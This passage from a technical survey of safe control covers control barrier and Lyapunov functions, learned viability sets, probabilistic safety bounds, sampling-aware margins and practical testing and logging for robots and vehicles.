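The algorithm measures how much the actor violates each condition, averages this over a sample of stored states, and adds a multiplier term and a quadratic penalty to the training objective. It treats safety and stability equally, and neither is a hard constraint because the violations are averaged.

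Only the backup controller prioritizes safety over stability. It takes over when the actor cannot satisfy both conditions, for example when a robot gets stuck behind an obstacle. It solves a quadratic program with the barrier conditions as constraints and the change in L as part of the cost, much like the design of Mestres and Cortés. But the barrier conditions have slack, so the system can leave the safe set even under this controller. The rules for switching to it and back are specific to each task.

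Zhao and colleagues ran two simulations, one in which a wheeled robot had to drive around obstacles and one in which a car had to keep its place in a line of five cars. They counted violations in every training episode, over ten training runs per task. Their method had far fewer violations than four methods without barriers, and in the car task the number fell quickly to zero. Violations did occur in the early episodes, and no theorem limits how many there can be.

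When the environment is random and unknown, a designer can learn a soft barrier together with a generative model of the environment. Such a barrier can limit the probability of failure, but failure remains possible. If the barrier B(x) is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average, then the probability of entering an unsafe state within N steps is at most B(x_0) + cN. With B(x_0) = 0.02, c = 0.0001 and N = 500, this bound is 7%.

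The bound is sensitive to errors in the model. If the true average rise per step is 0.001 larger than the learned model predicts, the bound grows by 0.5 over the same 500 steps. In simulated tests, learned soft barriers have produced a higher share of safe runs than methods for constrained Markov decision processes, but these tests measured the finished policy. The bound does not provide protection while the model is still poor.

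### Learning the viability kernel from recorded data

If exploration is too dangerous, the learner can use recorded data. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses such data to approximate the viability kernel. The method starts with all states that are currently safe, then repeatedly removes those from which no action leads back into the remaining set.

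For the system x_(t+1) = 2x_t + u_t with |u| ≤ 1 and the safe set |x| ≤ 2, the first round leaves |x| ≤ 1.5, the second |x| ≤ 1.25 and the tenth |x| ≤ 1.001. The limit is the kernel, |x| ≤ 1. After k rounds, the set contains the states from which the system can stay safe for k more steps.

With recorded data, a network learns in each round to classify whether a transition avoided a violation and ended in the set from the previous round. The labels are 0 or 1 regardless of the number of rounds. Methods that learn a discounted safety value instead have to locate the kernel's boundary from values that shrink towards zero as the horizon grows.

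The recordings show only what the earlier controller did. Wang and Zhang keep a state if an estimated 10% or more of the recorded behaviour from that state leads back into the set. If only full braking can save a car and the recorded drivers braked fully 2% of the time, the method may discard a viable state. It limits such errors by always keeping recorded states that were followed by enough safe steps.

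They prove that the learned sets converge to a subset of the kernel if the dynamics are deterministic and the networks' errors stay below a bound. That subset contains every region where the recorded behaviour was likely enough to stay.

The sets were tested on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and has to steer around a round obstacle. Using 200,000 recorded transitions, the method wrongly accepted 0.42% of the nonviable states and wrongly rejected 0.62% of the viable ones. An earlier method that also learns from recordings wrongly accepted no nonviable states but wrongly rejected 5.5% of the viable ones. Its overall accuracy was lower, but rejecting a viable state is a safer mistake than accepting a nonviable one.

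The method met the average-cost limit of 10 per episode on all 17 benchmark tasks, which used simulated robots and cars. Its average cost was about 0.4 on the robot tasks and 0.3 on the driving tasks, the lowest of the seven methods compared. The stated aim was zero violations, but the cost was above zero on 12 of the 17 tasks.

One reason may be how the controller uses the learned sets. It imitates good recorded runs and checks each action with another network. If the action fails the check, the controller takes whichever of ten similar actions has the lowest predicted cost, even if none of them would pass.

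Training causes no violations because the learner never acts. But the networks can learn to recognize unsafe states only from recordings that contain violations, so some violations must have occurred before training.

### A probability for the finished policy

Ma and colleagues aim to let a designer make a quantitative claim about the trained controller. Their method, ReCORS, learns a model and a policy together. It then records 1,000 runs of the trained policy and uses conformal prediction to set a margin around the model's forecast at each time step. An initial state counts as verified if the forecast from it, including the margin, avoids the unsafe states for all K steps.

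If n of N new starts pass this check, they bound the probability of a safe run from below by

(n/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)))(1 − α)(1 − δ).

Here α is the probability that a run leaves its margins, and δ is the probability that the sample of starts is misleading. They used N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which gives a bound of only 83% even if every start passes. Certifying a failure rate of one in a thousand would require a much smaller α and many more runs.

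The theorem also assumes that the margins hold with probability 1 − α from each start, whereas ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over the starts. The average guarantee is enough if the designer adds the failure probabilities instead of multiplying the success probabilities. With the same numbers, this gives a bound of about 87%, with 95% confidence in the sample of starts.

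Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five other methods in seven simulated settings. On a cart that balances a pole, ReCORS had a useful bound for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the others had one beyond 20. On the drone tasks, two of the other methods matched its bounds, but only with drones that hardly moved. Where another method earned a higher reward than ReCORS, it was much less safe.

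The bound, like the margins from held-out runs, holds only for the tested policy and for starting states drawn in the same way. The method had no safety guarantee while its model was being trained on random actions and then on a series of unfinished policies, for 300,000 steps on the drones and 9 million on the two largest tasks.

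## Testing the controller and tracing its failures

Ma and colleagues compute their bound from sampled runs, which can miss a failure completely. In the planar example, the controller gets stuck if it starts on a line behind the obstacle. Random tests would almost certainly miss that line, but a proof that covers every state would run into the conflict. A designer needs physical tests as well as a proof, because one hard stop on a test track can reveal that a car's brakes deliver only 80% of what the model assumes, which a proof about the model cannot.

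### Proving compatibility over a region

The first step is to eliminate the input from the two conditions, because checking state by state whether an allowed input satisfies both would never end.

At a gap of 40 m, the car's safety condition is a ≤ −3.33 and its stability condition is −a ≤ −1. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −4.33, which is false, so no acceleration satisfies both. By Farkas' lemma, a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some combination of them, with nonnegative weights, adds up to a contradiction like this one. Limits on the input add more inequalities to the set. V and h are therefore compatible on a region if no state in it has weights that produce a contradiction.

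If f, g, V and h are polynomials, the states and weights that produce a contradiction form a set described by polynomial equations and inequalities. The designer has to prove that this set is empty. To see how algebra can do that, take the set of numbers x with −1 − x² ≥ 0, and the identity

−1 = x² + (−1 − x²).

If any x were in the set, the right side would be at least zero, but the left side is −1, so the set is empty. The x² in this identity is a sum of squares, meaning a sum of squared polynomials, so it cannot be negative. A computer can search for identities like this using convex optimization.

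*Verification and Synthesis of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Control Barrier Functions* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proves that V and h are compatible if and only if such an identity exists. Earlier sum-of-squares methods also had to find a polynomial controller, so they could miss compatible pairs that need a different kind of controller. The exact test may require polynomials of very high degree, so in practice Dai and colleagues limit the degree and leave out some terms. Finding an identity under these limits still proves that V and h are compatible, but failing to find one does not prove that they are incompatible.

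The check took 0.05 seconds on a system with two state variables and one input between −1 and 1, and 213 seconds on a quadrotor that has 13 state variables and must not hit the ground. When V and h were designed separately for the two-variable system, the supposedly safe and stable region contained states where no allowed input satisfied both conditions. Sines and cosines are not polynomials, but the designer can treat s = sin θ and c = cos θ as state variables and add the equation s² + c² = 1.

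*Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* does not need polynomials. It gives the conditions to a solver that searches a bounded region for a counterexample. For the barrier alone, the input is easy to eliminate. If the input's size is at most ū, the best input adds ū|L_gh| to h', so the solver checks that

L_fh + ū|L_gh| > 0

wherever h = 0. This took less than 0.1 seconds. Checking compatibility took 166 seconds for the same two-state system and 75 seconds for a power converter with three states and two inputs. In return, the certified regions were larger than those from the sum-of-squares method. The solver tolerates small numerical errors, so it can report false counterexamples near the goal, where V and its rate of decrease both approach zero. A separate argument with a linear feedback covers that neighbourhood.

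Verification can be slow because of overlap between the sets that make up a safe region, as well as the number of state variables. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (Jiang and Clark, 2026) describes a safe region as a union of simple sets, each with its own barrier. For a two-state system with three disc-shaped sets, verification took 76 seconds when the discs overlapped little and 463 seconds when they overlapped heavily, because the method checks every combination of overlapping sets. Checking a stricter condition, which requires each barrier to work by itself throughout its own set, took about 1.1 seconds in both cases.

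All these proofs concern the model. They assume that f and g are exact, that the controller has access to the state, and that it can change the input at every instant.

### What happens between updates

A digital controller measures the state, solves its program and holds the input until the next update. If it updates 10 times a second and its car is closing on the one ahead at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 1 m between updates. If the car ahead brakes just after an update, the gap shrinks by at least 1 m before the controller reacts.

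Holding the input can break a constraint even when nothing unexpected happens. Suppose a robot can set its velocity directly and has to stay within 5 m of a post, so h = 25 − r², where r is its distance from the post. At the edge, driving along the tangent at 10 m/s satisfies the CBF condition, since h' = 0 at that instant. But if the robot holds that velocity for 0.1 seconds, it ends up about 0.1 m outside the safe set.

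Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, add a margin for this. If T is the time between updates and |h''| stays below M while the controller holds its input, the condition is

h' ≥ −(1 − e^(−αT))h/T + ½MT.

Over one interval, h can fall at most ½MT² below a straight-line prediction, and the last term compensates for this difference. For the robot, M is 200, so at the edge h' must be at least 10, which means it must drive inwards at 1 m/s. After 0.1 seconds it is exactly 5 m from the post again.

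The condition was tested on a simulated robot that had to drive around an obstacle to a target within 5 seconds, with 10 updates a second. From two of four starting directions, the ordinary barrier controller cut across the obstacle. With the margin, the program ran out of feasible inputs from all four. The remedy is to multiply the value that h must keep at the end of the interval, e^(−αT)h, by a variable ω between 0 and 1, which lets h fall faster but never below zero. With this change, the robot reached the target safely from all four directions.

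*Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) combines a verified barrier with a similar margin. The verification sets a lower limit on the barrier rate, and the update interval sets an upper limit. If the program has a solution at an update, the barrier stays nonnegative until the next update.

Updating the filter more often does not always prevent chattering or safety violations. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, simulated a filter that chattered and let the system leave the safe set even at 1,000 updates a second, because in some states the input had no effect on the barrier's rate of change. They also tested a small quadrotor that had to stay off the floor while its policy commanded it to descend. The barrier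 contained the square of the vertical speed, so L_gh was zero whenever that speed was zero. In those states every thrust satisfies the CBF condition, so the filter let the descent command through for a full 0.167-second interval. The filter's corrections then swung between −14% and +37% of the quadrotor's weight, and the quadrotor left the safe set.

Pulling the input towards a hovering command wherever L_gh is small kept the quadrotor safe and reduced the swings to about 2% of its weight. Rotating the safe set also worked. Using a smaller safe set with straight edges stopped the chattering too, but the quadrotor went slightly outside the new set a few times. Brunke and colleagues suspect that model error or the long interval was the cause.

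### What to log

For each run, the log should contain at least:

- the smallest value of h, measured more often than the controller updates
- the slack δ on the stability condition, especially at the end
- any slack on the safety condition, with its size and the number of steps
- the number of steps at which the program had no solution, and what the controller did instead
- the distance from the goal at the end

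Slack on the safety condition needs its own entry because a run can have it without a violation. With slack ξ, the program enforces only

h' ≥ −αh − ξ.

At h = 0 this allows h to fall at the rate ξ, so the invariance proof does not apply at that step. Whether the system leaves the safe set then depends on how far inside it is. With α = 1, ξ = 2 and a step of 0.1 seconds, h can fall from 4 to about 3.4, which is harmless, or from 0.1 to −0.11, which is a violation. A run with slack in 30% of its steps and no violations stayed safe, but the certificate did not guarantee its safety during those steps. Unlike ξ, the variable ω cannot push the required value of h below zero.

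The two counts together also help locate a fault. A violation with slack suggests that the controller had no safe input left, while one without slack suggests a wrong model or slow updates.

Kushwaha and Biron report slack and violations separately, and their Walker tests show why. In one setting, the constraint was so tight that the program used slack at most steps, and the robot broke its speed limit 84.5% of the time. Yet the filter changed only 6.2% of the actions, a rate that could be mistaken for evidence that the policy had learned to be safe. Testing early in training can also mislead. After 150,000 of the million training steps, every setting looked safe because the robot had not yet learned to move fast.

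### How much a clean record proves

If each run has a violation with probability p, N independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^N. For N = 1,000 and p = 0.3%, that is about 5%, so 1,000 clean runs show with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.3%. A fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day could still average three violations a day. Showing that p is below one in a million, at the same confidence, would take about three million clean runs.

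The runs have to be independent and resemble actual use. A thousand time steps from one run, or a thousand repeats from the same start, do not count as a thousand runs. If the designer changes the controller after a failure, the count starts again. Runs in a simulator bound only the probability of a violation in the simulator.

Many published tests are much smaller. Kushwaha and Biron's figures for the cart come from 10 episodes for each of three trained policies. Even if all 30 episodes were independent and none had a violation, the upper bound on the probability of a violation in an episode would still be 9.5%.

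Testing should therefore combine random runs with deliberately difficult ones, such as starts directly behind an obstacle, the heaviest load, the weakest brakes and the longest delay. The difficult runs reveal failures that random runs would probably miss, but they don't measure how often failures occur.

### From symptom to remedy

The same symptom can have several causes, so it helps to change one thing at a time. For example, if a robot leaves its safe set by a small amount, halving the update interval helps distinguish an error caused by infrequent updates from one caused by weak brakes. For the robot circling the post, halving the interval reduces the overshoot from 0.1 m to 0.025 m, whereas an error caused by weak brakes would hardly change.

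Retuning can also hide a cause without removing it. Jiang and Clark simulated a robot that got stuck at a square obstacle under two earlier methods. One merged four barriers into a single function, which created an undesired equilibrium. The other enforced several barriers at once and left the robot too little freedom. With both methods, changing the barrier rate changed only how far from the obstacle the robot stopped. When the controller enforced one barrier at a time and switched between them, the robot reached its goal.

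When a learned controller fails in use, the designer should first check whether its guarantee ever applied. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) learns a barrier from recorded data but proves invariance only for the ideal case with no learning or approximation errors.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Decisive check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest short of the goal, away from obstacles | A quadratic penalty that accepts slack, or an unmodelled force | At rest, δ = cV points to the penalty and δ near zero to the force | A linear penalty with enough weight, or a nominal feedback that needs no slack; for a force, a disturbance estimate |
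| Stopping at an obstacle | An undesired equilibrium on the edge of the safe set | h is near zero and the gradients of V and h point the same way; a sideways push shows whether the point attracts | Reshape V, or switch between targets |
| Chattering | An input that barely affects h, or a gain too high for the update rate | Plot L_gh next to the input, then halve the update interval | A backup input where L_gh is small, a different barrier, or a lower gain |
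| No feasible input | Input limits the barrier ignores, or margins that are too large | Solve the same step again without the limits, then without the margins | A barrier that includes the braking distance, a predictive filter, or better data |
| Small repeated violations | A weak margin for model error, or slow updates | Compare the measured h' with the predicted one, then halve the update interval | A larger margin for whichever error the check reveals |
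| Good training but unsafe deployment | A policy that relies on its filter, or states that the training data did not cover | Run the policy without the filter in simulation, and compare model errors in use with the margin | Keep the filter, and recalibrate the margin on runs of the final policy |
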